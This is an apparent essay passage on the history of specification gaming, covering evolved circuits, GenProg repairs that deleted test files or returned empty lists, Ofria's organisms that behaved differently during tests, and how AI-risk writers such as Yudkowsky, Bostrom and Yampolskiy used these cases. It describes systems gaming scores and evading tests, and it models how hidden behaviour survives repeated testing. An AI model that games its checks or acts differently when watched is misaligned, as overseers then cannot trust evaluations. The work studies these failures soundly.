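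That reason implies that better knowledge of human prehistory would make the process more controllable. Knowing the environment better would not have prevented the evolved exploits. Layzell knew his laboratory well, and Sims had written his simulator himself, but neither could foresee which of the many features of his environment the population would exploit.

These remarks show that Wallach and Allen distrusted artificial evolution and had identified two of its weak points, the missing goal and the uncontrolled conditions. But they didn't describe specification gaming, and it would be generous to say they anticipated it, since someone who followed their advice would have studied how morality evolved and would not have thought to check the score.

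### Matthias and the responsibility gap

Wallach began his lecture by saying that engineers often can't predict what their own systems will do. He cited automated trading, which he thought had worsened the Asian financial crisis of 1997. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had based an influential argument on the same observation in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). The paper is one of the few texts of the period in which an ethicist names genetic algorithms and draws a definite conclusion from how they behave.

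Matthias argued that people normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because that person controls it, and that control requires being able to predict the machine's behaviour. Machines based on neural networks, genetic algorithms and similar methods keep changing in use, so their makers cannot, even in principle, predict what they will do, and blaming the makers would be unjust. Nobody else has the necessary control either. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

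The evolved exploits bear on the second step. An engineer can predict that any loophole a search finds will raise the score and rely on something the score or the simulator left out, but not which loophole it will be. For example, a lift that learns to reduce passengers' average waiting time might discover that ignoring the top floor saves 99 passengers 10 seconds each, while the one person waiting there waits an extra ten minutes. The average would fall by almost 4 seconds. Nobody programmed the lift to strand people, and its maker may be genuinely surprised, but someone who had read Sims would have asked beforehand whether the average could fall while some passengers waited much longer.

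The record of exploits weakens Matthias's argument somewhat, because it makes one kind of failure more foreseeable than he allowed, but it doesn't refute him. A maker can know that there will be loopholes without knowing where they are, and even Sims, who knew more about them than most, advised expecting them and didn't claim to have removed them all. But it is reasonable to ask a maker to search for loopholes and to change the score when one turns up, as the evolutionary roboticists did. Matthias concluded that learning machines are unpredictable, and this directed attention to who should be held liable after a failure.

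### Howard and Muntean's evolved networks

Between 2014 and 2017, Howard and Muntean produced the most developed plan for evolving a moral agent. Their first model relied on genetic algorithms and on virtue ethics, which judges people by their character more than by single acts. Candidate moral actions would compete, and the best would survive. Ethical rules could supply the initial population or correct the results. In this view, an agent develops virtue through experience, so a method that improves its candidates over many generations seemed well suited. The first model was only a proposal, but by their 2017 chapter they offered MATLAB code and data on request.

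In the later versions, the evolving candidates are neural networks. A neural network turns input numbers into an output by passing them through layers of simple units, and the strengths of the connections between units determine the output. Muntean and Howard (2016), in *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)*, describe an agent that starts from data about how people typically behave and learns to classify actions as right, wrong or neutral. In a new situation, it should predict a behaviour "consistent with the training set". They recommend evolving the networks (neuroevolution).

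Howard and Muntean illustrate the approach with the ecologist Garrett Hardin's metaphor of a lifeboat that can't hold everyone in the water. Their agent reads a description of what a person in the boat does and judges the action. In the footnotes to *Artificial Moral Cognition*, they describe a more advanced version in which part of the input can flag a bad intention, such as saving a passenger in return for a bribe. Such intentions are "just data" to the agent. They add that designers can also constrain the evolution, for example by limiting the number of hidden layers or favoring networks that are simple or fast.

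The stated aim of matching human data implies a score, roughly the share of cases that a network classifies as people do. This measure is sensible, but a network can score well on it without learning anything about ethics. Suppose that people have judged 100 lifeboat cases and called 90 of them wrong. A network that answers "wrong" whatever the input scores 90%. Another network uses six hidden units to take intentions into account and scores 98%. If the designer also wants simplicity and deducts two percentage points for each hidden unit, the second network drops to 86%, and selection favors the first, which needs no hidden units.

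Machine learning researchers know this trap well and have standard ways to avoid it, such as giving the rarer verdicts more weight. Subtler traps would remain. If the people who compiled the cases tended to write longer descriptions of bribes, a network could score well by responding to length. The agent also relies on an outside source to flag bribery, so it can't detect a bribe that nobody has marked.

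Howard and Muntean planned to extend the model to NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen had published in 2002. NEAT evolves both a network's shape and the strengths of its connections. The networks start as small as possible, with inputs connected directly to outputs. A mutation can add a connection or split an existing one by inserting a new unit. Each addition gets a permanent serial number, which lets the program match corresponding parts when it combines two parents of different shapes.

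New units usually make a network worse at first, so NEAT protects them by grouping similar networks into species. It measures the distance between two networks as

δ = *c*₁*E*/*N* + *c*₂*D*/*N* + *c*₃*W*

Here *E* is the number of genes that only one of the two networks has and that fall beyond the end of the other's list, and *D* is the number that fall within it. *N* is the number of genes in the larger network, *W* is the average difference in strength between the connections they share, and the three constants weight the terms. The program divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species, so a crowded species can't take over and a new design has time to improve.

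All this improves NEAT's search without changing what it searches for. A network whose output depended on the length of a case's description instead of the morals of the case would get the same protection as any other innovation if it counted as a new species.

The 2017 chapter has 124 references, and its authors had clearly read about evolutionary computation. They cite the founding works on genetic algorithms and genetic programming by John Holland and John Koza, Kenneth De Jong's textbook, and a survey of evolved neural networks. None of the titles indicates that the work is about exploits. But titles are weak evidence of contents, and at least two of the works contain a relevant warning. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) argues that an agent that maximises rewards will often work at cross-purposes with people. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) retells the story of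 Layzell's radio.

The connections were even closer through NEAT's creators, Stanley and Miikkulainen. Stanley and Lehman had published their article on novelty search, with its example of the falling robot, six years before the chapter. Stanley, Miikkulainen and Hod Lipson, another researcher on the chapter's list, all later contributed to the 2018 collection of anecdotes. Howard and Muntean were thus one step away from several people who could have told them such stories first-hand.

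They were not the only machine ethicists to turn to evolution. They presented their model at AAAI's 2016 Stanford symposium, *Ethical and Moral Considerations in Non-Human Agents*, where three of the other thirteen papers on the programme came from Pereira's group, on cooperation, apology and guilt. As recently as 2023, Gudmunsen's *Artificial Moral Agency* looked to evolution as a route to artificial moral agents.

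*The Odyssey of the Fittest* (2025) reports an experiment of the kind that Howard and Muntean had in mind. It put agents, some of them controlled by networks that NEAT had evolved, through a long series of invented scenarios. After every 500 scenarios, the researchers optimised the agents and raised the danger, so that acting ethically conflicted more and more with staying alive. The best fitness rose during evolution. As the game became harder, the agents misjudged risks more often and behaved less ethically, and among the evolved networks the researchers found no correlation between ethics and fitness. Rising fitness therefore did not show whether the agents were becoming more ethical, and the researchers knew this only because they had measured ethics separately.

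## Writers on AI risk who cited the evolved exploits, 2001 to 2016

While Wallach was asking how anyone would describe the survival of the most moral, other writers were worrying about machines far more capable than people. Many worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, or at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed. They could read the same articles on evolved circuits and self-modifying programs as the machine ethicists. Some used these articles, but rather late, and mostly not in the texts where they criticised machine ethics.

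### Yudkowsky on evolution and training

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) rules out any safeguard that works only while the machine has limited intelligence. It has a section on wireheading, in which a system tampers with its own measure of success, and then one on directed evolution in goal systems. Eurisko's rule H59, which raised its own Worth by getting credit for other rules' discoveries, is a real case of wireheading from 1983. But when Yudkowsky discussed Eurisko in a blog essay in November 2008, he asked how far a program can improve itself and why Eurisko had stopped improving.

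Yudkowsky's best-known examples of misdirected goals were imaginary. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) describes an AI trained to make people smile that covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Another AI, built to value presses of a reward button, fills the solar system with ever-larger numbers recording its total reward. The essay also mentions directed evolution as a way to build a self-modifying system that keeps no fixed goal. Yudkowsky thought this might be enough for someone who wanted to wipe out humanity, which he considered easier than building a safe AI.

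Yudkowsky did use one real experiment in artificial selection, though on living animals, in a 2007 essay on group selection. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade bred groups of flour beetles, choosing the groups with the fewest adults to found the next generation. Some earlier biologists had expected selection between groups to produce animals that restrained their own breeding. Wade's beetles instead ate more of one another's eggs and larvae. Like Sims's falling creatures, they met the selection criterion in a way those biologists had not expected. Yudkowsky used the result to warn against predicting what an optimisation process will do by imagining what a considerate person would do.

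Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI and global risk came closer to evolutionary computation. He warned that evolutionary programming does not precisely preserve its target in the code it produces, which may do what its designers ask most of the time, under the conditions they have tested. This describes Layzell's oscillators and Thompson's circuit fairly well, but Yudkowsky's main example was a neural network. In the story he told, the US Army trained a network to tell photographs of forests with hidden tanks from photographs without them. The network also succeeded on photographs the researchers had held back, but it failed on a fresh set. The original tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

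Yudkowsky admitted in a note that the story might be apocryphal, because he had found no first-hand report of it. Lenat, and Bird and Layzell, had reported similar failures first-hand, and their reports would have been better evidence.

The chapter used the story to criticize computer scientist Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to build superintelligent machines that value expressions of human happiness. Yudkowsky (2006) told Hibbard in *Two draft papers*, a mailing-list exchange about the draft, that many researchers had made similar mistakes and that the chapter singled him out because he had published his. Hibbard objected that the comparison with the tank network did not apply to reinforcement learning in general.

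### The circuits in Bostrom and in MIRI's research agenda

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the evolved circuits to a large audience. They appear in his discussion of "tool" AI, the proposal that a very capable system could be ordinary software that carries out instructions and has no aims of its own. Bostrom replied that such software would still have to search for its solutions. In a box on the strange results of blind search, he described Thompson's tone discriminator and then the radio.

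Bostrom saw two dangers in a much stronger search. It might return a plan that meets the user's formal criterion in a way the user never intended. It might also become sophisticated enough to plan its own work, and could then start acquiring computers to search with. The circuits illustrate the first danger well but have little bearing on the second, because Layzell's algorithm did no planning.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) opened the first technical part of their research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, with the evolved radio. MIRI announced the agenda that December in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Bird and Layzell had been pleased that a simulation could hardly have evolved the radio, but Soares and Fallenstein took this as a warning that a system can behave well in a simplified test and then exploit something in the real world that the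 test left out.

Soares and Fallenstein concluded that even extensive testing would not be enough for a superintelligent machine, and that its designers would also need a formal account of what problem it is supposed to solve and why they should expect the machine to solve it. They compared this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the last. Claude Shannon's 1950 description of a search through a tree of possible moves showed what a perfect player would have to compute, long before anyone could build a strong one. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation for general intelligence.

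This is a lot to infer from one circuit board, and the short retellings omit that Layzell had loosened the score so that even noise was rewarded. How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots*, a popular article that mentions Bostrom's use of the story, says the software selected for an oscillating signal. The omission makes the radio look like a bizarre answer to a well-posed question, when the case is also about a designer who had to accept a poorer measure to get any result. That problem is more ordinary and probably more common.

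### From small searches to planning agents

The argument that these writers built on the circuits has three steps:

1. An automated search selects for the stated criterion and for nothing else.
2. A more powerful search considers more candidates, including ones its designers would never have thought of, so its best result is more likely to surprise them.
3. A machine much more capable than people would in effect be a very powerful search over plans of action, so the plan it chooses may satisfy its goal and still be a disaster.

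The evolved exploits support the first step about as well as evidence can. The second step, that a stronger search finds stranger solutions, holds only if some strange solution scores higher than the intended one. If actually delivering parcels earned a robot the most points, a better search would find robots that deliver better.

The third step is the weak one. Sims's creatures and Layzell's circuits had no model of the world and no aims, and none tried to stop anyone from changing the score. A planning agent predicts the results of its actions and chooses between them, so it can reach different loopholes. Suppose an exploit needs three particular mutations, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in a given candidate, and any one or two alone would lower the score. A run the size of Sims's, with 300 creatures over 100 generations, tests 30,000 candidates and has about a one-in-33,000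 chance of producing all three together. A planner that understood the mechanism could make all three changes deliberately.

Defenders relied mainly on the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro to show that advanced systems would be planners of this kind. In his 2008 paper on "basic AI drives", he argued that almost any sufficiently advanced system would try to protect itself, acquire resources and keep its goals from changing, since these help with nearly every goal. In his talk, transcribed as Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he appeals to a theorem from economics that an agent must act as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function, or others can exploit it. For example, an agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps it will have its original drink and be three pence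 poorer.

The theorem is too weak to support the argument. It doesn't specify what the utility function contains, and even a robot that spins in circles all day maximises a function that rewards spinning. Whether an advanced system will plan far ahead, about the whole world, depends on how people build it. *AI prediction case study 5*, which assessed Omohundro's argument as a forecast, classed its support as philosophical argument and expert judgement. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, conceded that the arguments were "primarily philosophical" and tried to make them mathematical. In their model, an agent that is indifferent to some region of its world will still strip that region of resources if they are useful elsewhere. But the model assumes an agent that maximises utility, so it can't show that real systems will do so. *The fantasies around "basic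 AI drives"*, a 2018 blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, objects to portraying AI systems as goal-seekers for which the end always justifies the means.

Yudkowsky had described a way to avoid this problem in 2001. A sceptic might imagine an AI that is asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into a computer, killing everyone. He pointed out that the story alarms people only because they all recognise this behaviour as unfriendly. If designers could build a machine that fully understood that judgement, they might not need to compromise on its design. The machine would also have to act on its understanding, and an evolutionary algorithm doesn't help with that because it rewards only what the score measures.

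### Their criticisms of machine ethics

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, tested the field's proposals with a thought experiment in which a "Golem Genie" of unlimited power enforces, literally and for ever, whatever moral theory someone gives it. If told to maximise pleasure, the genie fills the universe with tiny minds that each repeat one pleasant experience, and if told to minimise suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. Adding rules does not solve the problem either. If designers impose the rules from outside the machine's goals, the machine has reason to delete them or to build another machine without them. If designers write the rules into the goals, they must first define words such as "harm".

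Bottom-up methods fail for another reason. A machine that learns ethics from cases may pick up a coincidental pattern in them. To illustrate this, Muehlhauser and Helm quoted the version of the tank story told by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, in which the tanks were photographed on the sunny day. They left out Yudkowsky's warning about the story's origin. They concluded that goals must be explicit to be safe, and cited Bringsjord and his colleagues in support.

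They cited no work in evolutionary computation, although H59 or the radio would have supported their point about literalness better than a genie. They also said they did not have reinforcement learning agents in mind, which might just hijack their own reward. For lack of space, they left readers to test the Andersons' duty-based design. A machine ethicist could therefore reply that the argument was about imaginary machines and had skipped one of the field's working systems.

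The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wanted to replace the prevailing approach to machine ethics. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013), he complained that most papers in the field merely argued about which moral code to install, a question with no answer that everyone would accept. He also repeated Allen's worry that the moral Turing test sets too low a standard. In an interview with MIRI, he said that machine ethics aims to build an artificial ethicist, and that he was particularly concerned about machines making life-or-death decisions.

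Yampolskiy proposed instead that engineers confine a superintelligent machine and ask it only "safe questions", which people could answer unaided. For example, a scientist with two equally promising cancer treatments, each needing three years of work, could ask which to try first. A bad answer would waste three years but do no other harm, and the machine would have only one bit in which to hide a message. He also proposed that review boards vet research on general AI. He saw the main challenge as designing a safety mechanism that would still work after thousands of generations of self-improvement. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) added that this mechanism would have to give the machine the right goals from the start, because the machine would get round any constraint on its behaviour.

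Neither text uses an evolved exploit as evidence, even though "thousands of generations" describes Thompson's experiment almost exactly. The nearest precedent Yampolskiy cited was Diana Gordon's work on re-verifying software agents after they learn. In a survey of wireheading, he concluded that the problem remained unsolved in self-improving machines above a certain level of ability.

Actual failures became central only in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016), which used a list of past accidents to predict worse ones. (The co-author's name is a joke.) An early entry in its timeline, for 1982, describes a program that was supposed to make discoveries but discovered how to cheat instead. The program is plainly Eurisko. Yampolskiy had called machine ethics a wrong approach three years before the paper appeared.

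### Machine ethicists' replies

Some machine ethicists saw the literature on superintelligence as support for their work. The philosopher Steve Torrance wrote in 2012 that this literature was perhaps useful, because the prospect of superintelligent machines made machine ethics more urgent.

In *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, Shulman and colleagues (2009) had already granted machine ethicists their best defence, which was that the field usually had in mind agents less able than people, improved gradually by designers within a human society. They agreed that this assumption described the near future well and made the problem much simpler. It answers the Golem Genie argument, since the Andersons had no reason to fear that a pill-reminding robot would rebuild the universe. It doesn't answer the evolved exploits, because Sims's creatures were far less able than people and still scored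 well without doing what he intended.

Miles Brundage's *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014) is more an independent assessment than a reply. Brundage accepted that machine ethics might make good behaviour more likely in some situations, but argued that it could never guarantee it because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. He added that even a complete technical solution would not ensure good results for society. He shared much of the critics' pessimism, but his argument did not depend on superintelligence. His *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015) reviewed Bostrom's book respectfully.

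Santa Clara University's *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* used the critics' argument against MIRI. It reported that MIRI preferred machines that reason from principles over ones that use genetic algorithms, and remarked that a superintelligent machine might outsmart its minders anyway. MIRI and Wallach thus both distrusted evolution as a way to build safe machines, and neither had come to that view by studying the exploits in detail.

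### The move to reinforcement learning in 2016

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, most of them at Google and OpenAI, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It sorted accidents that the machine learning of the time might cause into five research problems. One was reward hacking, which they illustrated with a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. As evidence that reward hacking happens, they cited Thompson's work and the radio, though they gave the radio's intended task as keeping time. The evolved circuits thus reached mainstream machine learning researchers in an argument that did not depend on superintelligence.

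MIRI moved in the same direction when Taylor and colleagues (2016) proposed eight research areas for advanced machine learning systems, some of which concerned keeping a system safe when its objective is slightly wrong.

That December, OpenAI published an example that readers could understand without knowing about circuits. Its researchers had used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, but not for progress round it. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them each time. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way. It never finished the race, but its average score was about 20% higher than human players'.

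## The 2018 collection of anecdotes and what it can show

By the end of 2016, readers interested in AI safety could find the evolved radio, Thompson's circuit and the circling boat in a few well-known texts. Researchers in evolutionary computation knew many more such stories, which they told one another in the laboratory or used as comic relief in talks. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic organised a collection of them, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which they posted online in March 2018. The journal *Artificial Life* published a longer version in 2020. The collection contains the fullest accounts of Sims's falling creatures and Feldt's aircraft brake, along with several cases that few outsiders had heard of.

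### How the organisers chose the stories

The organisers sent a call for anecdotes to digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and selected what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The first version by Lehman and colleagues had 27 anecdotes and the journal version has 32, representing the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone who co-wrote a chosen submission became a co-author of the article, so the anecdotes appear under the names of the people who ran the experiments. This makes the collection much better evidence than the story of the tank-spotting network, which Yudkowsky could not trace to a first-hand report. But some of the events were more than twenty years old, so the researchers may have misremembered them. Lehman and colleagues say the collection was fact-checked but don't explain how.

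They sorted the anecdotes into four categories:

- **Misspecified fitness functions:** specification gaming that works through a flawed score.
- **Unintended debugging:** the search exposes faults in software or hardware, usually by exploiting them.
- **Exceeded expectations:** the search produces a legitimate solution that the experimenter had not considered or had thought impossible.
- **Convergence with biology:** digital organisms evolve something that also exists in nature.

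Legitimate solutions and convergence with biology account for more than half of the article's entries, and neither category is specification gaming. In one legitimate solution, researchers wanted a six-legged robot to have many gaits to fall back on if it was damaged. They searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground, and assumed that the robot couldn't walk if none of its feet ever did. The search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues put Thompson's circuit in the same category. The biological cases include self-copying programs that had been given no goal. Some lost their own copying code and reproduced as parasites by running a neighbour's.

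The categories don't quite match the distinction between exploits and honest solutions. For example, one entry under unintended debugging describes a simulated robot arm that did what the researchers wanted in spite of a bug. The arm had to reach a point in mid-air, but the bug had disabled its main motor. The evolved controllers still managed the task by turning the elbow slowly away from the target and whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round.

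An example closer to gaming appears under biology. When researchers breed computer programs, the programs tend to fill up with useless code, which greatly slows the search. This code doesn't raise a program's score, but it makes mutations less likely to harm the program's offspring. Suppose a program has 100 instructions, of which 50 matter, and a mutation changes one instruction at random. Half of the mutations will change an instruction that matters. If the program also carries 400 useless instructions, only a tenth will, so far more of its offspring keep their parent's score. Selection therefore favours programs that are hard to change, as well as the better programs the programmer wanted.

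### Krcah's jumping creatures

Peter Krcah, of Charles University in Prague, built on Sims's work in a different simulator and bred creatures to jump as high as possible. He scored each creature on the greatest height that its centre of gravity reached during the test:

score = max over time of *h*(centre of gravity)

Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Some produced tall towers that stood still and scored well because their centre of gravity was high from the start.

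To close the loophole, Krcah changed what he measured. He took the block that was closest to the ground at the start and scored the greatest height that this block reached:

score = max over time of *h*(block that started lowest)

A motionless tower now scored almost nothing. In the next experiments, some very tall creatures seemed to improve on the earlier jumps nearly tenfold, until Krcah watched them. Each had a few large blocks at the top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and somersaulted head first, which swung the foot upward. The foot had started as the lowest block, so its height earned the creature a high score without a jump.

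Krcah's repair failed because it still rewarded height. A pole that turns upside down lifts its foot by roughly its own length, so a longer pole scores more, just as a taller tower did under the old rule. Sims had published a precaution against falling as early as 1994, but it was for creatures that had to walk, and it would not have helped Krcah decide which part of a jumping creature to measure.

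Lehman and colleagues don't report a second repair. One possibility is to measure the gap beneath the whole body, by taking the height of whichever block is lowest at each moment:

score = max over time of [min over blocks of *h*(block)]

The tower would score nothing, because its lowest block never leaves the ground. The somersaulting pole would score little, because its head is near the ground when its foot is high. The new rule would still reward simulator exploits such as the collision error that threw Sims's creatures into the air, because their whole bodies rose.

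### GenProg's repairs

GenProg uses evolution to repair faulty software. A user supplies a buggy program and a set of tests, and GenProg breeds variants of the program, whose fitness depends on how many tests they pass. In their retrospective *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) credit GenProg with demonstrating that a machine could produce useful patches for non-trivial bugs. But programmers usually write tests with human colleagues in mind, and some of GenProg's variants passed the tests in ways those colleagues would not think of.

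MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the output was in order, but not whether it contained the same items as the input. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no items out of order. Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's developers, said in the conference talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* that the fix was to write more tests.

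A second exploit arose when Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, in *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, used evolution to repair low-level code. In some of these experiments, the fitness function compared each variant's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many programs that were plainly still broken suddenly received perfect scores, because one variant had deleted the files. With nothing to compare against, the test gave perfect scores to that variant and all the others. Eurisko's H59 had also changed a record on which its score depended, but that raised only its own score, whereas deleting the files raised every variant's score and left selection unable to favour good repairs over bad ones.

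In another project, researchers limited how much processor time a variant could use, so that endless loops would not hold up the search. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which never reached the limit because a sleeping program does no computation. A limit on elapsed time would catch them. Lehman and colleagues report that in all three cases the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

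Weimer described further cases in the talk. A small web server had a security hole in the function that receives data from visitors. The five tests didn't check whether this function worked, so GenProg closed the hole by deleting the function. Adding a sixth test was enough for GenProg to produce a good repair. In a project on the programming language PHP, two pieces of testing software interpreted an error code differently, so a program that always crashed was recorded as passing.

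Some of the other trouble was not gaming, because the variants gained no points from it. Variants used so much memory that the operating system began shutting down programs, sometimes including GenProg itself. Others emailed the developers so often that Amazon, whose computers they were running on, sent a warning about spam. These problems arose because GenProg was running randomly altered code on machines with real email and files.

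Weimer recommended checking whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass a test. This check takes minutes and would have caught the empty list, the sleeping programs and the PHP case. It works because test writers can list some useless programs in advance. It would have missed the server without its data function, because most of the server's functions still worked.

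### Ofria's organisms and the test chamber

Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, which are self-copying programs, adapt when mutations are frequent. Under these conditions, a slow copier can displace a faster one if mutations harm it less on average, according to Caltech's announcement of the research. Ofria wanted to study this robustness separately from speed, so he tried to stop the organisms from becoming faster.

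Ofria made the system pause after every mutation, move the mutant to an isolated test environment and measure how fast it copied itself. If it was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying rates stayed constant for a while, as intended, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. They had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so the test recorded no improvement, and they went back to copying quickly in the main environment.

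Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one. This helped, but copying rates continued to rise. The organisms could speed up by performing certain computational tasks, and they now performed them only some of the time. A mutant that skipped the tasks during its test would survive and could perform them later.

In a simplified model, the mutant performs the tasks with probability *q* on each occasion, and the system deletes it if it performs them during any of *k* tests. It survives with probability (1 − *q*)*ᵏ* and afterwards gets the benefit a fraction *q* of the time. Its expected advantage is therefore proportional to

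*q*(1 − *q*)*ᵏ*

which is highest when *q* = 1/(*k* + 1). With one test, the best rate is a half, and the mutant keeps a quarter of the full advantage on average. With ten tests, the best rate falls to about 9% and the average advantage to 3.5%. More testing makes the hidden behaviour rarer and less profitable, but in this model it always leaves some advantage in having it.

Ofria finally fixed the problem by no longer relying on a separate test. He tracked how fast the organisms copied themselves along each line of descent in the main environment, and the system eliminated any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. An organism could no longer do well by behaving differently when tested, because Ofria was now measuring the behaviour he cared about.

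Ofria had set no fitness function, but his rule for deleting mutants was also a specification, and the organisms met it without doing what he wanted. This case is the closest in the collection to Bostrom's worry about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while people are testing it and pursues its own goals once they can no longer stop it. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) presents Ofria's organisms as a real example, using the term for any system that learns to detect a test and hides unwanted behaviour during it.

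Ofria's organisms only partly resemble Bostrom's machine, which understands that people are watching and plans for the time when they are not. The organisms planned nothing, and the ones that copied quickly during the test disappeared from the population. For anyone who has to trust a test, this makes the case more worrying in one respect, because it shows that a system needs no intelligence to pass a test by behaving differently during it. The case gives no evidence that a capable system would form a plan like the one Bostrom describes.

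Muehlhauser had co-written the 2012 critique of machine ethics that features the Golem Genie, and he had a professional interest in such examples. But he learned of this one only in April 2021, from Carl Shulman, who had seen it in a Chinese social media post and then found it in the collection. By then the experiment was about twenty years old, and the written account had been public for three years.

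### Distant squares and stacked atoms

In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen taught a graduate course in artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin that ended with a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most students wrote programs that searched through possible moves, but one entry used an evolved neural network. The network gave the coordinates of its next move through units with an exponential output. Such units can easily produce the coordinates of a very distant square. If a unit's output is *e*ˣ, an input of 14 gives a number above a million.

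Networks that immediately played extremely far away won many games. Their opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the new square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match. If an opponent used one byte for each square, a move a million squares away in both directions would have required about a million megabytes. An opponent that stored only the occupied squares would have needed almost no extra memory.

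The score was the number of wins, and Lehman and colleagues don't report that anyone changed the scoring or limited how far away a player could move. The network's author may have been as pleased with its wins as Lenat was with Eurisko's fleet, but a teacher who wanted to see good tic-tac-toe would have learned nothing from these games.

William Punch's team worked with a group of physicists who wanted to find new carbon structures similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms. Stable structures have low energy, so the team scored each structure by its energy, with lower being better, using the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. The algorithm found extremely low energies by putting all the atoms at the same point. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, the team asked in return why their model had allowed it.

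The physicists changed the model so that atoms could not overlap. The next run again produced very low energies, this time by breaking a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. They had presumably tested the model only on arrangements of atoms that a physicist would consider, but the search also tried others.

Experts in other fields had similar surprises. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that performed twice as well as designs that had seemed likely to be optimal. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions. The search produced layouts that scored very highly on a standard geological measure, but an expert dismissed them as obviously impossible piles of angular rocks. Lehman and colleagues conclude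 that fitness functions often leave out what experts know so well that they don't think to write it down. The experts in these cases could still reject a bad answer as soon as they saw it.

### Why so few of the stories reached print

Lehman and colleagues give three reasons why researchers had not published such results. First, surprise is subjective, and many scientists think it has no place in a scientific article. Second, the surprising behaviour was usually unrelated to the research question or interfered with studying it. Third, researchers by convention report the final successful experiment as if it were the only one they had run, and they risk criticism from reviewers if they don't.

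The convention would explain why Sims published only the precaution against falling in 1994. Someone who learns about evolutionary computation from its articles will therefore see many corrected fitness functions but few of the failures that led to the corrections.

However, Lehman and colleagues go too far when they write that the phenomenon, though "common knowledge to experienced digital evolution researchers", is "nowhere to be found in the academic literature". The accounts of H59 and the evolved radio were in print by 2002. Schoenauer and colleagues published the geological case in 1999, in a paper whose title calls evolutionary algorithms "fitness function debuggers", and Weimer told the GenProg stories at a conference in 2013. Lehman and colleagues write more accurately in the introduction to the collection that some such results had appeared in print and most had not. Nobody had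 put them together and presented them as a general phenomenon.

The collection addresses biologists, users of evolutionary algorithms, and AI safety researchers. Biologists often object that digital evolution is "only a simulation", and Lehman and colleagues reply that a system that keeps surprising its makers can't just be reflecting their assumptions. They advise users of evolutionary algorithms to distrust their own fitness functions, to watch how the winning solutions behave instead of relying on the scores, and to examine their designs as an adversary would. For AI safety researchers, who worry about reward functions that look sensible but lead to perverse results, the collection provides real examples. It also suggests that evolutionary experiments might be good training for people who design rewards, because experienced users of evolution get better at guessing what a score will produce,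 although it still surprises them.

Lehman and colleagues don't mention machine ethics in the text or the references. They cite *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but none of the machine ethicists who had proposed evolving moral agents. People in evolutionary computation thus saw that their experience was relevant to other people's attempts to control AI, but they associated those attempts with AI safety.

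### Many exploits, but no rate

The collection is strong evidence that exploits are not limited to one program or one careless designer. They occurred in physics simulators, software tests, board games and models of chemistry, and the designers of these experiments included some of the most experienced people in the field. Weimer's talk, given five years earlier, describes the empty list, the deleted file and the sleeping programs in much the same way. It is therefore a check on the collection's versions of those stories, though not an independent one, because Weimer is also a co-author of the collection.

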